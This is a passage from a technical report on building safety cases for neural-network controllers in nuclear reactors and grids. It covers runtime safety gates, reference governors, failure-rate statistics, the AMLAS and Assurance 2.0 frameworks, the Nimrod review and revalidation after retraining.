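with the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the model predicts no violation. If the last target was 80 percent, the request is 100 and the model predicts trouble above 92, κ is 0.6. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) proves that the constraints always hold, using the fact that the previous target stays acceptable under its assumptions. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) warns that this isn't always the case. For example, a target that was safe under yesterday's temperature limit may not be safe under a tighter one today.

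For grid dispatch, the gate can project the proposed set-points onto the power-flow constraints, which means finding the nearest set-points that satisfy them. In the earlier three-line example, power stations inside the city must produce at least 200 MW when demand is 1,600 MW. Suppose there are two stations and the network proposes 90 and 50 MW. The projection solves

minimise (*G*₁ − 90)² + (*G*₂ − 50)² subject to *G*₁ + *G*₂ ≥ 200

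and raises each station by 30 MW, to 120 and 80. If the second can produce only 70 MW, the answer is 130 and 70.

Projection is quick and reliable with the linear DC equations. With the full AC equations, a solver may miss the nearest point or find no acceptable point, so the gate needs a default. Repeating the last set-points is a poor default if demand has risen since. A successful projection still returns the nearest safe dispatch, which may not be the cheapest.

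### How good the gate has to be

With 2,000 clean simulated runs, the builder can claim that the illustrative controller would drive power to the trip level at most 0.75 times a year. The safety case permits 0.01. If the gate fails independently of the network, it may miss at most

0.01 / 0.75 = 1.3 percent

of the unsafe commands that would otherwise lead to a trip. This counts a run of bad commands in one excursion as a single miss.

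A gate that met ONR's usual claim for a class 2 system, 1 failure in 100 demands, would just be enough. At the usual claim for class 3, 1 in 10, it would leave 0.075 challenges a year, which is too many, so the gate would probably need the fuller case expected of a safety system. With the gate in place, the network needs 2,000 clean runs instead of 150,000.

Engineers can use the same zero-failure arithmetic to plan tests of the gate. To support a miss rate of at most 1.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, the gate has to stop about 225 independent unsafe excursions without a miss. But each of the two bounds has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so confidence in both together may be only 90 percent. To restore 95 percent, engineers can calculate each bound at 97.5 percent confidence, which raises the number of excursions to about 340.

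The 2,000 clean runs contain no such excursions, so engineers have to produce them, perhaps with a falsification tool or a deliberately bad network. These artificial excursions may not resemble the mistakes the real network would make. A proof that the gate stops every unsafe command in the model avoids this problem, and engineers can then focus their tests on the code, timing and wiring.

### When the gate and the network share a sensor

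In the earlier example of a power sensor frozen at 80 percent, the network keeps withdrawing the rods, and a gate that reads the same sensor permits every command. At full withdrawal speed, true power reaches the 110 percent trip level after 150 seconds, even though both the network and the gate have worked as designed.

If the sensor fails in this way once in 20 years, it adds 0.05 challenges a year:

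0.75 × 0.013 + 0.05 ≈ 0.06.

That is six times the permitted rate, and even a perfect gate would reduce it only to 0.05. The 2,000 runs would not reveal this if the sensor worked in all of them.

If the gate has a separate sensor that is out of action 1 percent of the time, independently of the first, the extra 0.05 falls to 0.0005. But if the builder uses one of the trip system's sensors for the gate, a fault in that sensor could disable the gate and weaken the trip system at the same time. The gate can also check whether the reading is plausible. After ten seconds of full-speed withdrawal, power should have risen by about 2 points, so an unchanged reading suggests a sensor fault.

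Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) learned similar lessons from controlling real reactors by computer. The lessons listed in *Digital control for nuclear reactors* include having a separate safety system and validating both signals and commands.

### Gates tested on reactors and in simulation

MIT tried a gate on its 5-megawatt research reactor in the 1980s. Bernard, Lanning and Ray, in *Use of reactivity constraints for the automatic control of reactor power*, limited the reactor's net reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction grows or shrinks. The controller had to be able to stop the rise at the target power simply by reversing the rods or whatever else it was moving. In simplified form,

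time needed to cancel the reactivity ≤ τ × ln(target power / present power),

where τ is the time in which power would grow by a factor of about 2.7. With τ at 100 seconds, power at 80 percent and a target of 100, the right-hand side is about 22 seconds. Rods that need 15 seconds would pass, and rods that need 30 would not. This is the Simplex idea of recoverability applied to a reactor.

One aim of the MIT scheme, stated in the patent *Apparatus and method for closed-loop control of reactor power*, is that no automatic control law whose decisions it reviews should ever challenge the safety system. Bernard and Lanning (1986), in *Issues in the Closed-Loop Digital Control of Reactor Power*, reported that an amended licence allowed general closed-loop digital control of the reactor. Avoiding challenges to the safety system then depended on the controller's design.

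*Demonstration of the reactivity constraint approach on SNL's annual core research reactor* reports that the method later worked on a very different reactor at Sandia National Laboratories. By 1991, a joint team had demonstrated on both reactors a controller that could safely raise power about 100,000-fold in a few seconds (*Reactivity estimation and validation for the control of reactor neutronic power*). These demonstrations are the strongest precedents here for a gate on a real reactor. They didn't involve a neural network, but the constraint doesn't depend on where a command comes from.

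More recent reactor work has used simulators. In *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022), a reference governor intervened about 347 seconds into a load change and stopped power from falling further, to keep a heat-exchanger temperature above its minimum. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, a reference governor checked the targets from a reinforcement learning supervisor. It intervened as intended, but the temperature in the detailed simulator still exceeded the 890-kelvin limit because the governor's faster model slightly underestimated it. If that model can underestimate the temperature by 2 kelvin, engineers should set the governor's limit at 888 kelvin.

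Damare and colleagues provide the best figures for a neural controller behind a gate. They used an industry-standard real-time simulator to model a microgrid (a small local grid) with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the solar inverter's voltage, which had to stay within 3 percent of its nominal value. The fallback was a conventional droop controller, which adjusts output in proportion to the deviation. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the gate predicted the value of a barrier certificate one step ahead, subtracted the largest possible prediction error, and switched to the droop controller if the result was zero or less. It also switched if the microgrid's state was too close to the edge of the region where the error bound held.

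| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A dummy controller that keeps raising the voltage, 100 runs | The gate switched about three steps before a violation, with voltage 0.46 percent below the limit |
| Normal runs of the neural controller | The gate never switched |
| 19 inputs designed to make the neural controller fail | All led to violations without the gate and none with it |
| Average time to reach the target voltage, solar panels only | 67.5 ms for the neural controller, 102.3 ms for the fallback |

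By the zero-failure bound, 19 successes support only the claim that the miss rate is at most about 15 percent, and even that assumes randomly drawn inputs, which these weren't. The safety case therefore depends mostly on the proof. The proof doesn't cover noise, which the researchers leave for future work, and it relies on a simplified model of the microgrid. In 100 comparisons for each of three set-ups, that model's voltage differed from the simulator's by at most 0.21 percent. This is encouraging, but a live microgrid could differ more from the model.

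### A proposed gate for a microreactor

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious gate for a transportable microreactor. A learned model suggests movements of the control drums. If its predictions differ too much from the live plant, the system demotes the suggestion. Otherwise, a simplified physics model runs about 100 variations of the proposed action and rates the action's physical validity. The system rejects any action that breaks a hard limit on reactivity or temperature, however highly the learned model ranked it. A conventional protective fallback then takes over, and the system alerts a human supervisor.

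Grosvenor and colleagues have built a prototype in which a predictive controller turns simulated drums. They describe the rejection gate as a research target, so there is no measured miss rate for it. They also plan to report the learned model's performance separately from the whole system's, which would make a reviewer's job easier.

The number of variations needs more justification. If they are drawn at random from the uncertainty about the plant, 100 runs without a failure support only the claim that the action fails in less than 3 percent of cases. A certified error bound on the physics model would be stronger evidence. The design calls for one, but the simulations needed to produce it have not been done. The plan also trains the learned model on data from the detailed physics simulations that the gate depends on, so an error in those simulations could cause errors in both programs, even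 though they work differently.

### Noticing that the plant has left the envelope

The gate's proof holds only inside the operating envelope, so another monitor must detect when the plant leaves it. The simplest monitor compares each measurement with its permitted range, so it can't detect an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values, such as high power with cold coolant. A monitor that compares the model's prediction with the next measurement can detect some of these combinations, but it needs time. If an unmodelled effect raises power by 0.05 points a second instead of the permitted 0.025, the difference after ten seconds is at most a quarter of a point, which is less than the permitted sensor error.

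Engineers could also check the network's own confidence estimate. Grosvenor and colleagues advise against relying on this estimate, because a learned model can assign high confidence to wrong outputs in conditions that were not in its training data.

False alarms add up quickly at one check a second. The illustrative reactor performs 500 manoeuvres a year, each lasting 17.5 hours, which requires 31.5 million checks. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would therefore cause about 32 needless switches to the fallback each year. If the fallback holds reduced power for an hour each time, the plant loses 32 hours of load-following. The added safety risk could be more serious than the lost hours. If each takeover has a 1-in-1,000 chance of driving power to the trip level, 32 of them add 0.032 challenges a year, three times the whole budget.

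Requiring three alarms in a row before switching would reduce needless switches. If each check has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the reactor would have about one needless switch in 30 years. Sensor noise that lasts several seconds would make the checks far from independent, so needless switches would be more frequent than that. The requirement would also delay the switch by two seconds, during which power can rise by 0.4 points.

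Missed alarms matter too. If the plant never left the envelope during a year of shadow operation, the true rate could still be as high as three departures a year. A monitor that misses one in ten would then leave 0.3 a year unnoticed, and the builder must show that at least 29 in 30 of those are harmless.

### What a human supervisor can add

If an operator caught nine in ten of the excursions that the gate missed, the gate could miss 13 percent instead of 1.3 percent. Whether a builder can reasonably count on the operator depends mostly on the time available. A common rule of thumb in nuclear design is to give no credit for operator action in the first 30 minutes after a fault.

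| Event in the illustrative reactor | Time available | Reasonable credit |
|---|---|---|
| The gate misses full-speed withdrawal at 101.5 percent power | About 42 seconds to the trip level | None |
| The power sensor freezes at 80 percent during full-speed withdrawal | 150 seconds to the trip level | None |
| Xenon slowly shifts power towards one end of the core | Hours | Perhaps 9 in 10, with training and a clear alarm |

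An operator who sees only the faulty sensor's reading can't correct it, even with hours to act. Claiming the credit in the last row therefore requires a separate display of the power distribution, a written procedure and evidence from exercises.

Remote supervision weakens the case further. Grosvenor and colleagues want a distant person to be able to intervene or shut the microreactor down, but they expect the command link to be degraded or absent at times, so the safety case can't depend on that person while the link is down. Sharing one supervisor among several reactors could also overload that person. In military field studies they cite, one person could supervise 100 robots, but the workload repeatedly passed an overload threshold.

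### Whether the gate removes the benefit

The microgrid results are evidence that a gate can be cautious enough to be safe and still let the neural controller do useful work. The neural controller reached the target voltage about a third faster than the fallback, and the gate didn't interfere in normal runs. However, those runs amounted to about 50 minutes of operation, and the gate could wait until just before a violation to intervene because its model was very accurate.

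The objection is stronger for a plant that engineers know less well. With the doubled disturbance bound from the previous section, a gate would have to stop withdrawal at 100.1 percent and would interfere constantly. Measuring the plant more accurately would help more than improving the network.

The share of time that the gate is active can also understate how much of the neural controller's benefit is lost. Suppose all of that benefit comes from the 10 percent of hours when demand changes quickly, and the gate overrides the controller for half of those hours. The gate is then active only 5 percent of the time but removes half of the benefit. Builders should compare the gated controller with the fallback running alone, using demand from the same days. If the difference is small, the fallback alone is the better choice, since it needs no gate and has a much shorter safety case.

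## Assembling the safety case and keeping it valid

A builder who keeps the neural controller now has proofs, simulated runs, plant records and tests of the gate. The safety case has to show a reviewer how this evidence supports the claim that the risk is acceptable, and it has to remain valid after the next fuel change or retraining. Most published advice on writing such a case for a learned component comes as templates.

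### Templates for learned components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method that Ofgem lists among the methods companies should consider. AMLAS divides the work into six stages. In each stage, engineers produce evidence and fit it into a ready-made argument pattern, and the six arguments together form the component's safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and counts 34 items of safety evidence.

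| Stage | What it must produce, besides an argument | Example for the load-following controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The network's share of the permitted trip demands |
| 2. Requirements | Requirements that developers can train and test for, with validation results | No withdrawal command above a set power reading |
| 3. Data management | Justified data requirements, the data sets, and validation results | Simulated manoeuvres with new and old fuel |
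| 4. Model learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | The 1,249 weights and the training record |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and a log | The output-limit proof and the clean runs |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | Rig tests and a record of gate interventions |

The top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. AMLAS explicitly assumes that these requirements are correct and leaves the argument for them to the whole system's safety case. For the reactor, a separate argument would therefore have to justify every step from the hazard down to the permitted number of trip demands.

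AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, where the data exist before training starts. The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), keeps that focus. AMLAS suits a network that imitates an existing controller. Reinforcement learning generates its own data during training, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the data sets of stage 3 with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see.

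Their example is a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 random trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

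The vehicle passed the random trials but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. The random trials are also weaker evidence than they appear. The vehicle succeeded in 60.2 percent of 1,000 trials, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as low as just under 58 percent. The requirement limits the vehicle's time in unsafe zones to 20 steps, but the reported result is an average over missions, and an average of 15.5 can include many missions above 20.

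The verifiers also used a model checker, which gave a success rate of 60.4 percent. They had estimated the model's transition probabilities from 5,000 trials, so this result is empirical even though it came from a formal tool. The properties printed in the paper swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they would require a collision rate of at least 60 percent. The reported results follow the intended meaning, so the error may be only in the paper.

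The 2021 template by Dong and colleagues starts with the top claim that the whole system is "acceptably safe". Because that is vague, the argument substitutes the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. This step needs a side-claim that a system meeting those requirements is safe enough, which engineers support by arguing that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. A fault tree then divides the numerical requirements among the components, with another side-claim that the fault tree is adequate. The argument ends with a reliability figure for the learned component.

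The template uses claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) notation. Its side-claims help a reviewer because they contain much of the judgement. Dong and colleagues only outline the side-claim about the fault tree, and they leave the required level of safety to each country's regulations. Their reliability calculation is for classifiers and treats successive inputs as independent, so the load-following case has to count whole manoeuvres rather than single inputs.

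Kläs and colleagues argue in parallel that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and that the component meets a numerical target. Evidence from operation counts towards the target along with test results. In their stop-sign example, a monitor catches 85 of about 200 known failures. They credit it with catching 30 percent, the lower confidence limit, which raises the permitted failure rate in testing from 0.15 to 0.21 percent. If 0.1 percent of the test images have wrong labels, each of which could hide a failure, the permitted rate falls to 0.11 percent. For a controller, the equivalent of a wrong label is a simulator scoring an unsafe manoeuvre as safe. If that happens in 1 run in 100,000, it uses up half of the permitted failure rate of 2 in 100,000.

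Experts still have to judge how often the component will meet conditions outside its tested scope. Kläs and colleagues recommend detectors for unfamiliar inputs but doubt that anyone can justify a figure for the advanced detectors, because no representative collection of unfamiliar inputs exists. They also exclude analysis during development from the numerical claim, because it removes faults without showing how often the remaining ones cause failures. On a strict reading, a formal proof would count only towards the ALARP claim. That seems too restrictive, since a proof can show that no failure remains as long as its assumptions hold.

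Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) offers a choice of three claims: that the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, that other components prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it adds. The load-following case relies on the gate and the trip, so it rests mostly on the second claim. Adelard also reviews recent standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles and ISO/IEC 5469 on AI and functional safety, both from 2024. In its route map, Adelard judges that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessment, so the builder can't replace the argument with a certificate.

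### A robot in a nuclear storage pond

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents a safety case for a hypothetical robot on a British nuclear site, written with comments from ONR and Sellafield. The robot surveys a spent fuel pond more than 10 metres deep. A learned image classifier helps it navigate, and other learned components may have contributed to its route planning.

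The top claim is that the robot is adequately safe for its task. Supporting it requires

- a study of the alternatives that justifies using this robot,
- an analysis of the hazards, and safety requirements derived from it,
- a design that complies with those requirements and with standards and good practice, and
- a safety management system for the robot's use.

Anderson and Dennis assume that the study of alternatives favoured the robot. Several parts of the case are placeholders because the robot is hypothetical and has no design documents.

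Possible hazards include splashing from the propellers, a hydrogen explosion at the surface and a robot that nobody can retrieve. The safety case covers only one in detail, a collision with the pond or its contents. Anderson and Dennis estimate that a collision would give a dose below 2 millisieverts, roughly a year of natural background radiation in Britain, and they give two ways to prevent one.

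The simpler design surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it presses a microswitch, which opens a safety relay and cuts power to the propellers. Engineers can analyse this guard with ordinary methods because it has few parts, and nothing the classifier does can keep the propellers running. The safety case still needs a minimal claim that the guard won't have to act too often. Otherwise its parts would wear out, or operators might start to ignore it or switch it off.

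The more ambitious design lets the robot steer away from obstacles. A conventional sensor, such as ultrasound or lidar, checks for obstacles independently of the classifier, and the robot takes avoiding action if either detects one. The classifier can therefore add a warning but can't cancel one from the sensor. A program with explicit rules chooses the action, and a model checker could verify those rules. If avoidance takes too long, a timer can stop the robot.

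Anderson and Dennis write that no safety claim about the learned components is feasible at present, so they make the claim about the sensor and the rules instead. They are reasonably certain that the whisker design could be used now. The steering design needs better tools, because the existing framework for verifying such rules is academic software that depends on Java.

The steering design lets the classifier affect safety a little, because a false warning could make the robot turn towards something else, which the sensor and the rules would have to prevent. The whisker design avoids this problem but gives up some of the benefits of autonomy. It also works partly because a robot without power floats. After a trip, a reactor still needs cooling and the grid loses the reactor's output, so there is more reason to give the load-following controller a gate that acts before the trip.

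### Combining proof and test

Let *F* be the event that power reaches the 110 percent trip level during a manoeuvre, and let *A* mean that all the assumptions of the closed-loop proof hold. Either *A* holds or it doesn't, so

P(*F*) = P(*F* and *A*) + P(*F* and not *A*) ≤ P(*F* given *A*) + P(not *A*).

The proof makes P(*F* given *A*) zero. The remaining risk comes from the chance that an assumption fails, which only evidence about the real plant can bound. With several assumptions, P(not *A*) is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, even if the failures are related.

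The first result for the illustrative controller falls short of the permitted failure rate. The proof that power stays below 105 percent assumes that unmodelled effects raise power by at most 0.025 percentage points a second. The 300 plant records support only the claim that this assumption fails in at most 1 percent of manoeuvres, which is 500 times the permitted rate of 2 in 100,000.

The target concerns the trip level, however, so the engineers can repeat the proof for 110 percent with looser assumptions. If the gate stops withdrawal at a reading of 101.3 percent, the sensor errs by *s* points and the unmodelled push is *b* points a second, then

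highest power = 101.3 + *s* + 1.9 + *b*/0.02,

where 1.9 is the part of the coast-up that the model explains. With *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.025, this gives the earlier 104.95 percent. With *s* = 2 and *b* = 0.09 it gives 109.7 percent, still below the trip level. The sensor can be four times worse and the push more than three times larger before the trip has to act.

A failed assumption also doesn't always cause a trip, and the builder can take credit for that. If the gate fails, for example, power reaches the trip level only if the network also gives unsafe commands. The table adds up the remaining possibilities, using the earlier figures for the network and the sensors.

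| How power could reach the trip level | Times a year |
|---|---|
| The gate works and all assumptions hold | 0 |
| The gate misses an unsafe command | 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 |
| The power sensor sticks while the gate's own sensor is out of action | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 |
| The unmodelled push exceeds 0.09 points a second | 0.001 |
| The proof is wrong | 0.001 × 0.75 = 0.00075 |
| Total | 0.00975 |

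The total is just below the permitted 0.01. The figure for the push corresponds to one event in 1,000 years. Plant records alone could support that figure only if they covered about 3,000 years without such an event, so it depends on a physical argument about what could push the power that hard.

In the last calculation row, an assessor allows 1 chance in 1,000 that the verifier or the model's equations are wrong. If either is wrong, another 2,000 clean runs, with the gate on and a more detailed simulator, limit trip demands to 0.75 a year. Without those runs, the assessor would have to allow for a trip demand in each of the year's 500 manoeuvres, and this row alone would be 0.5. Testing is therefore still necessary even with a proof. However, this row is an average over the assessor's doubt, and a British inspector might not accept it.

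### The case for the illustrative controller

The top claim is that the gated controller triggers the trip at most 0.01 times a year inside the operating envelope. This follows by calculation from some of the claims below, and the others connect it to the hazard and to the real plant.

| Claim | Status | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 trip demands a year makes the risk tolerable | Judged | Fuel can overheat locally while total power is normal |
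| The trip fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands | Tested | Demands caused by the network may differ from those in the tests |
| Nothing that makes the controller fail also disables the trip | Judged | Engineers used the same reactor model to train the network and set the trip |
| With the gate working and the assumptions true, power stays below 110 percent | Proved | The model may leave out an effect that matters |
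| The gate misses at most 1 in 100 unsafe commands | Tested | Artificial excursions may not resemble the network's real mistakes |
| Without the gate, the network would cause at most 0.75 trip demands a year | Tested | The simulated manoeuvres may be milder than those in service |
| The power sensor sticks at most once in 20 years, and the gate's sensor is out of action 1 percent of the time | Tested | The same technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly |
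| The unmodelled push exceeds 0.09 points a second at most once in 1,000 years | Judged | The plant records come from operation under the old controller |
| The installed gate matches the one in the proof | Tested | A scaling error may affect only values that nobody tested |
| If the reactor leaves the envelope, a conventional controller takes over in time | Judged | A slow departure may go unnoticed |

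Only one of the ten claims is proved, but without that proof the builder would need 150,000 clean runs instead of a few thousand. Four claims depend on judgement, and no amount of computing would settle them. The builder has also used nearly the whole budget, so a reviewer could reject the case because it leaves almost nothing for turbine faults and operator errors. The obvious remedy is a better gate. If the gate missed 1 command in 200 instead of 1 in 100, the total would fall to 0.006.

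### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Royal Air Force's fleet of Nimrod surveillance aircraft between 2001 and 2005. On 2 September 2006, one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The probable cause was fuel that leaked onto a hot air duct.

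Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and left about 40 percent of the hazards open, and an independent adviser didn't stop them. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

Nancy Leveson argues that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because asking them to show that it is safe invites this bias. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operate the equipment write more of them, and calling them "risk cases". Defenders of safety cases reply that bias affects any assessment in which a builder collects the evidence, including a compliance checklist, and that outsiders can at least challenge a written argument.

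The Nimrod case is good evidence that a bad safety case can look finished, but weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because Haddon-Cave blamed poor work and thought good work would have found the problem. Leveson's advice is still sound for a neural controller, because a builder can always produce another thousand test runs without a failure.

*Assurance 2.0*, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2020, tries to make the search for problems part of the safety case. It builds on the CAE notation and records each doubt as a "defeater", an entry attached to the part of the case it challenges. A defeater could, for example, challenge the claim that the unmodelled push exceeds 0.09 points a second at most once in 1,000 years.

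- Someone could challenge the claim itself by reporting a turbine fault that once pushed power up by 0.1 points a second.
- Someone could challenge the evidence by pointing out that the recorder averages over ten seconds and hides short peaks.
- Someone could challenge the reasoning, because the records come from the old controller and the claim is about the new one.

The engineers then investigate each defeater. If they refute it, both the defeater and the refutation stay in the case, where a later reviewer can challenge the refutation. If the defeater is right, they have to change the claim, the design or the evidence. If they can't settle it, they may accept it as a residual doubt and explain why they consider it tolerable.

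The doubt about the old controller would probably end up in this last group. Suppose the engineers run 300 manoeuvres in a staged trial with the network in control, and the largest push is 0.03 points a second. That result is reassuring, but 300 manoeuvres can't establish what happens once in 1,000 years. Adelard still lists the effect of such doubts on an ALARP argument as a topic for research.

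Defeaters won't prevent confirmation bias if the people who wrote the safety case also write all the defeaters, since they can choose doubts that are easy to refute. The independent team that ONR already requires could write some of them. A reviewer should also ask how many defeaters led to a change. If there were 80 and the engineers refuted every one without changing anything, the search for doubts probably wasn't serious.

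### Retraining, new fuel and software updates

The third claim in ONR's mock safety cases was that the system continues to meet its requirements. For AI, Adelard expects almost any change to the training data, the algorithm or the training process to require complete revalidation. Even reordering the training data can produce a noticeably different model, which will probably have some new errors and lack some old ones.

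The illustrative case reduces this burden, since its closed-loop proof is about the gate, not the network. The table shows which evidence would lapse.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | What engineers repeat | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Output proofs, simulated runs, and trials of the old network | All of these | The proof about the gate, and the sensor records |
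| New batch of the same fuel | None, if the core stays within the ranges in the proof | Measurements of rod strength at start-up | The rest of the case |
| New type of fuel | The coast-up calculation, the bound on the push, the simulator's validation and the simulated runs | Plant measurements, the closed-loop proof and the runs | Proofs about the network's outputs |
| Different pattern of demand | The simulated runs, and perhaps the envelope | Runs with the new mix of manoeuvres | The proof, if demand stays within its limits |
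| New compiler or control computer | Tests of the installed programs | Rig tests, and the comparison with the verified versions | Proofs about the weights and the reactor model |
| Replacement power sensor | The error limit, the fault rate and the argument for independence | Calibration and fault analysis | The proof, if the new sensor stays within its limits |

After retraining, the two sets of 2,000 simulated runs would take about eight hours on one processor core, and the plant trials would take months. A builder therefore has good reason to save up improvements and retrain once, perhaps during a refuelling outage, instead of whenever new data arrive. The gate's own tests still count as evidence, but someone has to reconsider whether the artificial excursions resemble the new network's mistakes.

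On a power grid, the evidence can become invalid even if the controller's owner changes nothing. For example, if a neighbour's new inverter makes the local voltage more sensitive, the stability proof for a voltage controller may no longer hold. The safety case should therefore list the grid data it relies on and who will report changes.

Gradual drift is harder to notice. Adelard notes that a learned component usually does best on conditions that were common in its training data. If a plant used to make large power changes once a month and now makes them every day, it may still be inside its envelope even though the chance of failure has risen. Training on a wider range of conditions makes a model less sensitive to such drift but may reduce its accuracy somewhat.

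A network that keeps learning in service would keep changing after it was tested. Adelard thinks such a network would be infeasible to justify in most cases. A gate only partly solves the problem, because the builder could no longer use the 2,000 runs to set an upper limit on how often the network gives unsafe commands. In the worst case, the network would give an unsafe command in all 500 manoeuvres a year. A gate that misses 1 in 100 would then let through 5 trip demands a year, 500 times the permitted number.

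To repeat any of this work, engineers need to know exactly what they tested. Adelard wants configuration control of the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the final model. It also advises operators to consider during development whether they will have the resources to maintain the justification. For some plants, it may be best to use AI only where operators expect very few changes.

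### Credit for operating experience

Suppose the gated controller runs for five years without a trip demand. At 95 percent confidence, this supports a rate below 3/5 = 0.6 trip demands a year. That is slightly better than the 0.75 from 2,000 simulated runs, and it comes from the real plant, but it is still 60 times the permitted rate. Ten reactors with the same network and gate would lower the limit to 0.06 in the same time, if the reactors are similar enough and their failures are independent. Reactors that follow the same grid will often receive the same power demand at once, so ten of them may provide less evidence than ten independent reactors would.

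If the builder retrains the network after five years, the new network has no operating record. Records of whatever stayed the same can still count, such as how often the sensors fail, how late signals arrive and how often demand leaves the envelope. Records of unmodelled effects on power count only if the new network moves the rods in much the same way as the old one.

Adelard sees operating experience as a way to fine-tune an AI component to its environment, and lists as a research question what builders may claim from that experience. Fine-tuning conflicts with using the experience as evidence because it produces a new network, and the manoeuvres used to train that network can't also count as its failure-free record.

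Operating experience can refute a claim in the safety case much sooner than it can confirm one. One claim in the case is that, without the gate, the network would cause at most 0.75 trip demands a year. Engineers can check this by replaying each gate intervention in the simulator with the gate switched off. If four interventions in the first year would have ended in a trip, the claim is probably wrong, because a network that met it would produce four or more in less than 1 percent of years. The engineers should then reopen the case, even though the trip has never had to act.
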